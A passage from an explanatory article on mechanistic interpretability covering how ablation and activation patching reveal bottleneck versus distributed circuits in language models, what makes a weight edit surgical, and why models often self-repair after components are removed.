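# Bottleneck and Distributed Circuits in Language Models, and When an Edit Can Be Surgical

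## What are circuits, ablations and model edits?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training determines its behaviour by adjusting millions or billions of stored numbers, called weights. Because nobody sets these numbers by hand, even the people who build a model do not know in advance how it arrives at a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its researchers look for circuits, which are groups of internal parts that together produce one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. They mostly do this by disabling a part of the model, which is called ablation, and checking whether the behaviour continues. Sometimes removing a single part stops the behaviour, but in other cases it continues because many parts contribute to it or a backup part takes over. This difference affects whether anyone can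 edit a model to change one behaviour and nothing else.

### From text to prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer of the model in turn computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the residual stream.

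A layer holds two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head scores the positions up to and including its own, takes a mix of information from the ones that score highly, and adds that mix to the stream where it sits. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much early circuit research relied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all. For any one position the arithmetic is

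hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is the summed output of that layer's heads and mₗ is the output of its MLP block. Applied layer after layer, this makes the final vector equal to the starting vector plus everything that every head and MLP block has added along the way. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a contribution stays in the stream unless some later part actively cancels it. A head in layer 10 can therefore use what a head in layer 2 wrote, and nothing in the design stops several parts from adding much the same thing.

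After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

### A sentence to test on

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small because it involves real language but can be solved by a simple rule. The rule collects the names, removes any that occurs twice, and gives the one left over. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and partly because the names, places and objects vary in a controlled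 way.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Here that is logit(Mary) − logit(John), and a positive value means the model gives Mary the higher probability. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, because the ratio of their probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

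The logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John), isolates the choice between the two names, because a head that raises the score of every name equally doesn't change it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives another reason to prefer this measure. Each logit comes from multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed vector for that token, so the logit difference measures how far the stream points along one fixed direction, the Mary vector minus the John vector. (A rescaling step just before the end makes this approximate.) Because the stream is a sum of contributions, the logit difference is very nearly a sum too, and each head or MLP block adds to it or subtracts from it. Probabilities don't add up this way, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

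The measure can rise because the wrong answer's score fell, so damage to the model can look like improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores for the right and wrong answers separately.

The Mary-minus-John vector is an example of a direction: a fixed vector in the residual stream along which some piece of information is readable.

### Components and circuits

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, a layer or a single weight. Researchers can represent a model as a graph, with components as nodes and a connection wherever one component's output can influence another. A circuit is the set of components and connections in that graph that produces a given behaviour.

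Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John sentences. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to turn attention away from John, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. If someone disables the name movers, backup heads take over. To see whether such a circuit accounts for the behaviour, one can disable everything outside it and measure the logit difference again. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running in their main experiments, so their claim covers only attention heads. In a side experiment, the model still did the task well when they disabled any single MLP block after the first layer, but it failed when they disabled all of those blocks at once.

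The researcher also decides how finely to divide the model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided GPT-2 small into pieces with about 32,000 connections between them. Their search program kept 68 of those connections for another simple task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. More recent work often uses smaller pieces. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, argue that whole heads and MLP blocks play many unrelated roles across different texts, so they build their circuits from features, smaller units that they extract by training a second model to imitate the MLP blocks of the first. The size of the pieces affects what a finding means, because a behaviour may depend on one MLP block and still use many of the neurons inside it.

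### Ablation and patching

To ablate a component, a researcher overwrites its output while the model runs, and has to choose what to put there instead.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. If the behaviour breaks, the model relied on something in that output, but possibly only on its average value, which later components may use as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues note that zero is an arbitrary value, and they got noisy results from zero ablation.

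Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. If the behaviour then fails, it needed information that varies across those texts, because the average preserves whatever they have in common. For example, one name occurs twice in every Mary and John sentence, so an average over such sentences would preserve the clue that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store; Carol gave a drink to".

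Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. If the behaviour then fails, this shows that it depends on something that differs between the two inputs. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, following an argument that replacing outputs with zeros or averages pushes a model into internal states far from any it reaches on real text.

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, a more general technique in which a researcher copies a component's activation (its output on a particular run) into another run. For example, the clean prompt might be "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt might end with "Mary gave a drink to" instead. This one-word change switches the right answer from Mary to John. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other and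 overwrites a single component's activation with the saved value. The resulting logit difference is typically between its values on the two unpatched runs. Repeating this for every component shows which swaps affect the logit difference.

Activations can be copied in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and shows whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. They also warn that patching can only detect differences between the two prompts. Swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that handle the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, since both prompts need them equally.

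### Two ways to change a model

All of these are interventions on activations, the values a model computes as it runs, and they leave the model itself unchanged. Someone who controls the running model can make the effect last by repeating the intervention on every run, for example by adding or removing a direction in the residual stream, but the effect ends when they stop.

The alternative is to edit the weights. The change then affects every later run and is kept in every copy of the model. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on new examples and may shift all the weights a little, while a targeted edit changes only a few. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) patched activations to find where a model recalls a fact, then replaced the fact by making a small calculated change to one weight matrix. Patching shows which parts of the unedited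 model a behaviour depends on for the tested prompts, but a weight edit must have the right effect on every text the model later processes.

### What counts as surgical

An edit is surgical if it is small, changes the target behaviour in all its forms, leaves everything else unchanged, and lasts. One false fact can illustrate all four standards. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

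Efficacy means that the edit changes its target. Given "Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the edited model should continue with "Rome". Meng and colleagues' efficacy score on CounterFact, their own test set, is lenient because an edit passes if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. Stricter tests require the new answer to be the most probable.

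Generalisation means that the change holds when the prompt is reworded and carries over to the fact's consequences. If asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the edited model should give directions to Rome, and if asked what else is nearby, it should suggest Roman sights. Meng and colleagues show their model doing both. An edit can have high efficacy and still generalise poorly. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL with a limit on how much each weight could change, efficacy reached 99.1%, but the new answer was more probable than the original on only 48.7% of rephrased prompts.

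Consequences are harder to test than rewordings, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) scores them separately as portability, which includes aliases, causal relationships and reversed relations. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, after which the model should answer "Akshata Murty" when asked who is married to the prime minister. Even the method behind the Rome edit fails on reversed relations. According to Meng and colleagues, a model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. It is also unclear where the consequences stop. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that a single fact connects to thousands of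 others, so a rigorous edit would have to produce a whole consistent imaginary world. Tests can only sample the consequences, because nobody has a list of what else would be true if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

Specificity means that an edit leaves other behaviour unchanged, so the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. Questions about close neighbours of the edited subject can catch failures that questions about unrelated facts miss, as two tests by Meng and colleagues show. On a benchmark that asks about a randomly chosen unrelated fact, GPT-2 XL answered 23.2% of questions correctly after plain fine-tuning, almost as many as the 24.2% it answered correctly before. On CounterFact, which asks about similar subjects that share the old answer, the same method cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. On GPT-J, it achieved perfect efficacy but got nearly 90% of the neighbouring questions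 wrong. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and two of the editing methods they compared also made the model describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist.

An edit is durable if the old behaviour does not return under other prompts or after further training. Scores for efficacy, paraphrase and neighbours do not measure this. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly named the new president of the United States after an edit, but went back to Joe Biden when the prompt first asked "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" A similar test for the tower would mention Paris before asking where it stands. When the prompt began with an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, models edited with two leading methods reverted in 70% and 73% of cases. The rates are probably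 lower for ordinary edits, because the test set contained only cases that already met the paper's definition of a superficial edit.

Further training also tends to weaken edits, even when it is unrelated to the edited fact. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* In one case, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50% after light fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions, and to 24% when the fine-tuning could adjust every weight. A few combinations showed no loss, and in some the success rate rose slightly.

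People can also deliberately recover the answers that an edit replaced. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a short prefix to place before a question, leaving the edited weights unchanged. The prefix restored the model's original answer for about four in five edited facts, none of which were used in training it. Ordinary users wouldn't go to this much effort, and recovery hardly matters when the old answer is just the name of a former prime minister. But developers also use edits to remove personal information from a model, and in that case a recoverable answer means the edit has failed.

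## What separates a bottleneck circuit from a distributed one?

A bottleneck circuit contains at least one component whose removal alone destroys the behaviour, meaning that the logit difference falls to about what it would be if the prompt gave no information about which answer is correct. In a distributed circuit, several components each contribute part of the behaviour or duplicate one another's function, so the behaviour fails only when enough of them are removed at once.

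The vocabulary isn't standard. Other authors write "concentrated" or "localised" for bottleneck circuits and "diffuse" or "redundant" for distributed ones, and some use "bottleneck" and "distributed" to mean something else. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls a point in a network a causal bottleneck if all the information going from one component to another has to pass through it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of six neurons as distributed because they sit in six different layers. That use of the word describes where the neurons sit rather than what happens when someone removes them. A bottleneck also need not be dedicated to one behaviour, since a component can be indispensable for the Mary and John sentence simply because the model needs it for everything.

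### Five toy circuits

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4 on the Mary and John sentence. The corrupted prompt names three other people, so the model has no reason to prefer Mary to John, and the logit difference is 0. Removing a component here means resample ablation from that prompt. Five quite different circuits could produce the same 4:

| Circuit | How it produces the 4 | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
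|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One component does everything | 0 | – | 0 |
| Sum | Four components add 1 each | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either-or pair | Two components side by side, each enough alone | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both-or-nothing pair | Two components side by side, both required | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | Three stages in successive layers, each working on the output of the one before | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the definition above, the sum and the either-or pair are distributed, and the other three have bottlenecks. The both-or-nothing pair has bottlenecks even though its two components share the work, because sharing protects a behaviour only if part of the work is useful without the rest.

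Removing components in pairs reveals more than removing them one at a time. In the sum, removing one component causes a drop of 1 and removing two causes a drop of 2, so the effects add. In the either-or pair, removing either component alone causes no drop, but removing both causes a drop of 4. In the both-or-nothing pair, removing either component causes the full drop of 4, so removing the other as well has no further effect.

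The relay spans three layers, and every stage is a bottleneck. Someone who found important components in many layers could easily mistake it for a distributed circuit, although removing any one of them breaks it. The Mary and John circuit would be a relay if it had only one head for each step. A researcher can't distinguish the relay from the both-or-nothing pair by removing components alone, but can by restoring them. Restoring one clean output in the corrupted run returns the relay to 4 from any stage, because the later stages recompute from it, while the pair stays at 0.

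Mueller traced a chain of units in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Units in layer 0 detect particular numbers. They feed units in layer 1 that respond to number sequences in any order, which feed units in layer 2 that respond to increasing sequences. Those feed a unit in layer 3 that promotes the next number in a list. These stages aren't necessarily bottlenecks. In a transformer, any later component can read what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream, so information may bypass a stage.

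Even when each stage depends on the one before it, the output also may not depend on the earliest stage. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks, and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Dependence is guaranteed to carry through if the middle step lies on every path from the first step to the last and the first step can put the middle step into any of its possible states. Mueller thinks single neurons will rarely meet this condition, because the number of paths between two neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them.

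### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use logic gates to describe the same patterns between a receiving component and the components that feed it. The both-or-nothing pair is an AND gate, where the receiver has its effect only if all the inputs are present. The either-or pair is an OR gate, where any one input is enough. The sum is an ADDER gate, where the inputs contribute separately and their effects add up. Chen and colleagues allow an ADDER gate to have just one input, so the solo circuit is a one-input ADDER gate, and the relay is several of these in a row.

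They also built the gates into a toy transformer with one layer and two attention heads. The input is all zeros and each head adds a constant of 1, so each head always outputs 1. A receiver adds the two outputs to get x, then applies a function m(x). The functions use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

For the AND gate, m(x) = ReLU(x − 1). With both heads running, x is 2 and the result is 1. With one head removed, x is 1 and the result is 0.

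For the OR gate, m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The result is 1 with both heads running, stays at 1 if either one is removed, and drops to 0 only if both are removed.

The ADDER gate uses m(x) = ReLU(x). Chen and colleagues raise the second head's constant to 1.5 to distinguish the two heads' contributions. The result is 2.5 with both heads, 1.5 without the first, 1 without the second and 0 without either.

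The two heads are the same in the AND and OR versions, which differ only in how much input the receiver needs to respond fully. So you can't tell from the heads alone whether one is a backup for the other.

The logit difference is very nearly additive, so components that write straight to the output form an ADDER gate more or less automatically. An AND or OR gate needs something non-linear in between, such as an MLP block or an attention head that reads the combined signal. Chen and colleagues found that the three name movers in GPT-2 small feed the output as an ADDER. They found OR gates further back, where several heads doing the same job feed one of the heads that turn attention away from John. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. For example, a name mover needs input both from the heads that suppress the repeated name and from heads that detect the repetition.

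Chen and colleagues sorted the connections in GPT-2 small by running two searches, one with noising and one with denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same receiver and measured the effect by KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. In AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one, while in ADDER gates it did much more. In OR gates, removing one did very little, but this result was nearly guaranteed because a connection was labelled OR only if noising had missed it.

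It is harder to say how many gates of each type a model has. On the same model and tasks, one search program returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another returned mostly ADDER connections. The labels also depend on the noising and denoising searches returning circuits of similar size. If the noising search keeps many more connections, some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND.

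A real circuit can contain all three gates. In another toy example from Chen and colleagues, an AND gate with inputs A₁ and A₂ and an OR gate with inputs A₃ and A₄ both feed an ADDER. Suppose the AND and OR gates each contribute 2, so the total is again 4. Removing A₁ leaves 2, while removing A₃ leaves 4. Reducing the total to 0 takes three removals, such as A₁, A₃ and A₄. The circuit as a whole is distributed, but half of the behaviour depends on A₁.

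This example also shows how a published circuit can mislead someone editing the model. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour includes only one of A₃ and A₄, so a search for it will drop the other. Removing every component in that circuit would still leave a logit difference of 2, which comes from the dropped component.

### Two forms of redundancy

Ablating one component at a time is a version of philosophers' but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test is known to have trouble with redundant causes. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) uses the example of Jane and Julie, who both poison Bob. If each gives half of a lethal dose, both are responsible under the test, since Bob would have lived if either half had been missing. If each gives a full lethal dose, neither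 is responsible under the test, because the other dose would have killed Bob anyway.

The two full doses are a case of overdetermination, in which both causes act and either would have been enough. In preemption, one cause acts and a second would have acted if the first had failed. Mueller explains the difference with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit it together, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later.

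Both forms give the same removal results as the either-or pair: 4, 4 and 0. In the overdetermined version, both components send their signal all the time, and either signal alone is enough for the receiver. In the preempted version, component A adds 4, and component B adds 4 only if A is removed. B is a backup component, meaning one that matters little in the intact model but much more after another component has been removed. A researcher who looks only at what each component writes in the intact model can see both members of an overdetermined pair but will miss the backup.

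Mueller illustrates preemption in a language model with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates for only part of the lost effect. If it compensated fully, ablation would miss the first cause too, just as stopping Suzy would not have saved the bottle.

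In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, and suspected that causes of the same effect usually add up, in which case removing them one at a time can detect each. Shilov and colleagues have since found an apparent case of overdetermination in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The word after "an" should begin with a vowel sound, and six neurons between layers 2 and 14 push the model towards such words. Removing all six makes the model continue "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential".

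To test how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues switched off all the other MLP neurons in those six layers except four that matter for a large share of all texts. They then tried all 64 combinations of keeping and removing the six on 100 prompts known to depend on the group. The mean KL divergence from the model's normal prediction was 0.06 with all six in place and 4.56 with none of them. Removing any one neuron, even the strongest, left it between 0.06 and 0.07. The strongest is the layer 14 neuron, which brings the divergence down to 0.68 on its own. Removing it together with the layer 5 neuron raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing the layer 12 neuron as well raised it to 2.20.

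Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". The order of the layers is a reason to classify it as overdetermination rather than preemption. The neuron in layer 14 comes last, so removing it can't change the outputs of the other five. Whatever makes it dispensable is therefore in the residual stream even when the neuron is intact.

Another group in the same model, which copies words from earlier in the text, has a bottleneck neuron in layer 23. Removing that neuron alone raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

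Testing all 64 combinations was feasible because there were only six neurons. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so researchers mostly remove components one at a time and accept that they will miss some. Mueller argues that this could systematically hide particular kinds of behaviour, because some kinds may be more redundant than others. The method also makes circuits look more concentrated than they are, because the components it detects are the ones without a substitute.

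### One behaviour, different units

The six "an" neurons form a distributed circuit if each neuron counts as a component, but a bottleneck if the whole group counts as one. On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the group and the four generally important neurons, but removing everything else in the MLP blocks of those layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in all, gave 0.053. The MLP blocks after the first layer of GPT-2 small are similar, since Wang and colleagues could remove any one of them but not all.

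Larger units are more likely to be bottlenecks. In the extreme case, the entire residual stream between two layers is trivially a bottleneck for every behaviour, because it is the later layers' only input. Mueller accepts it as a causal bottleneck but points out that such a coarse unit is hard to interpret, and sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among neurons or attention heads, which are easier to interpret.

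Removing more neurons doesn't always do more damage, though. When Shilov and colleagues removed all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the four generally important ones, the median divergence was 3.15, lower than when they removed only the six neurons. Presumably, some of the other neurons were pushing the prediction the wrong way once the six were gone.

Directions complicate matters further, because a direction isn't a part of the network like a head or a neuron. Take the sum circuit and let v be a vector of length 1 such that the logit difference is v · h, where h is the final residual stream. Each of the four heads adds v to the stream, so

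h = r + 4v

where r is everything in the stream that has no component along v. The logit difference is therefore 4. To remove the direction, subtract from h its component along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v = r

Now v · h′ = 0 and the behaviour is gone. One operation after the last of the four heads replaced four removals, and one would still be enough if forty heads wrote along v. A behaviour can thus have a compact representation, carried by one direction, even when the computation is distributed across many components that write to that direction. A researcher who removes heads and another who removes directions could reach opposite conclusions about this circuit without either making a mistake.

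Shilov and colleagues expect that some of their neuron groups work like this, with neurons in successive layers reinforcing one or two shared directions, but they have not tested it. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) notes that most interpretability research now acts on directions rather than neurons. This makes studies more likely to report compact representations.

Researchers preferred directions partly because they believed that each neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, argues that this belief was largely mistaken. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained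 unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

Much of the disagreement is about that last condition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into subunits, gives some examples that are hard to fit under one description. It split three neurons in a small Gemma model into 19 to 24 subunits each, and one of those neurons responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

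Even if Cammarata is right about how many jobs each neuron has, whether a circuit is distributed depends on how many neurons share the same job, and six do in the "an" group. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in their prediction error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These totals cover everything a model does at one token, so we can't tell from them how many neurons any one behaviour uses. They do suggest that larger models won't become simple to edit just because they need a smaller fraction of their neurons.

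### A matter of degree

The toy circuits have exact zeros, but real ones seldom do. If one component adds 3.4 and the other three add 0.2 each, the total is still 4, but removing the largest component now leaves 0.6. Most people would call this circuit a bottleneck, though strictly the behaviour survives. In a circuit of forty components that add 0.1 each, each removal loses 2.5% of the total. No natural line separates the two kinds of circuit, so it is more informative to report the share of the behaviour that the worst single removal destroys, and the number of removals needed to destroy nearly all of it.

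Dyrkolbotn meets the same difficulty in the poisoning case. If Julie gives Bob a full dose and Jane adds 1% of one, few people would call Jane a cause of his death, but most would if she added 99%. Since any cutoff between the two would be arbitrary, Dyrkolbotn proposes treating anything that contributes to the outcome as a cause. Researchers who measure logit differences already treat components as contributing by degrees. But as Mueller points out, they usually then keep only the components above a chosen threshold, which again sorts components into causes and non-causes.

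The choice of measure has a similar effect. In the original sum circuit, removing each component lowers the logit difference by a quarter of its original value. If the test is only whether Mary still ranks above John, the model passes even with three of the four components removed, so an additive circuit looks redundant.

The result also depends on what replaces a removed component's output. Conmy and colleagues tested their search program on two tiny transformers whose algorithms they already knew. The program did poorly when it replaced outputs with those from a corrupted input, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

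The same components can change type from one set of prompts to another. Mueller imagines two neurons, one that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. On prompts with many terms of both kinds, either neuron alone may be enough, so the pair behaves like an OR gate. On a prompt about rivers and mountains, only the geography neuron detects anything, so it becomes a bottleneck.

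The "an" neurons are a real example of this. Removing all six does serious damage on most prompts but changes almost nothing on a small minority. Many of those prompts end in common phrases such as "to give you an", after which the model still predicts "example".

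## Why does a model often keep working after an important part is removed?

A model can lose a component that contributes a great deal to a behaviour and still perform almost as well. One reason is that later components read the residual stream, so their outputs change after the removal, often making up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The usual explanation is that backup components switch on. A paper from October 2026 disputes this and argues that the later components were already cancelling part of what the removed one wrote, and stop doing so once it is gone. The difference matters for editing because a backup component can bring back a behaviour that an edit was supposed to remove, while a component that only stops cancelling adds nothing of its own.

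### Backup heads in GPT-2 small (2022)

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while tracing the circuit for the Mary and John sentences. They sorted its heads into seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
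| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads (four) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name movers (three) | Attend to Mary and raise that name's score |
| Negative name movers (two) | Attend to Mary and lower that name's score |
| Backup name movers (eight) | Copy Mary to the output when the name movers are missing |

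They found the name movers by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what a head sends along one chosen route, here directly to the output. To check that they hadn't missed any, they removed all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the search with those heads removed, found other heads that affected the output directly, and labelled the eight strongest as backups.

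Only four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Two others attended equally to Mary and John and copied both, and the last two mostly copied John, the wrong answer.

The backups are also easy to leave out of a circuit. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit with no backup heads and no negative name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. A larger gap appeared only when they removed whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, because only the model had backup heads to compensate for the loss.

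Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same backups in more detail while testing a method for finding them. On their prompts the logit difference was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the eight backups' direct contribution in favour of Mary rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In a purely additive circuit that ratio would be 1. The higher ratio means that the two groups can partly substitute for each other, like the either-or pair.

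Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so they couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85. The model still kept two thirds of its logit difference, so the backups' response is only part of the reason the behaviour survives.

Wang and colleagues suspected that models develop backups because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A network trained this way does better if it doesn't rely on any one part.

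### The Hydra effect (2023)

Self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a seven-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout.

They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer's attention heads or one MLP block at a time. For each removal, they compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls after the removal, once later layers have responded to the change. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large, since a removal also deprives later layers of information they use.

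To find out why, McGrath and colleagues remeasured every later layer's direct effect after each removal. In one example, they removed the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

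McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how two quite different mechanisms can give the same result. Let x be a component's output, with the value u in the intact model. A later component reads x and adds f, so the total is

y = x + f

Under erasure, f = −x. The later component cancels whatever it reads, so y is 0 both before and after the removal.

Under true self-repair, f = 0 when x has its normal value u, and f = u otherwise, so y is u both before and after the removal.

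Removing x leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, so you can't tell them apart from the total effect alone. Under erasure, x already had no net influence on y, while under self-repair the model has a working substitute for x.

Neither mechanism has an obvious purpose, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components, which would favour models that can tolerate the damage, but they describe this as conjecture.

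### Repair on ordinary text (2024)

These results came from narrow sets of prompts, and the Hydra experiments removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models running on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

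Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so removing the head improved the prediction there. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

They did identify two causes. One is the rescaling step before the final logits, called LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because a head that supports the right token tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. S falls to a smaller value S′, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. If D is the change in the head's direct effect, the change in the logit is

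(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes the stream 2% shorter, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the loss disappears even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the logit of a single token, on average. The same formula holds for a logit difference, but a 2% rescaling matters much less there, because 2% of a logit difference of 2.57 is only 0.05. Gong and colleagues confirmed that rescaling doesn't cause the backups in GPT-2 small to respond. When they held it fixed, the backups' importance still grew by about 80% as much.

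### Components that push the other way

The other cause Rushing and Nanda identified is erasure, in which later components counteract an earlier one. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. If someone removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. Anyone who expected it to fall by x will conclude that the model repaired 0.7x, although the model has no spare component.

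A few neurons in the last MLP block often did much of this repair. In Llama-7B, that block has 11,008 neurons, and the most important one made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the important neurons weren't always the same. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. An editor therefore couldn't prevent the repair by deleting a short, fixed list of neurons.

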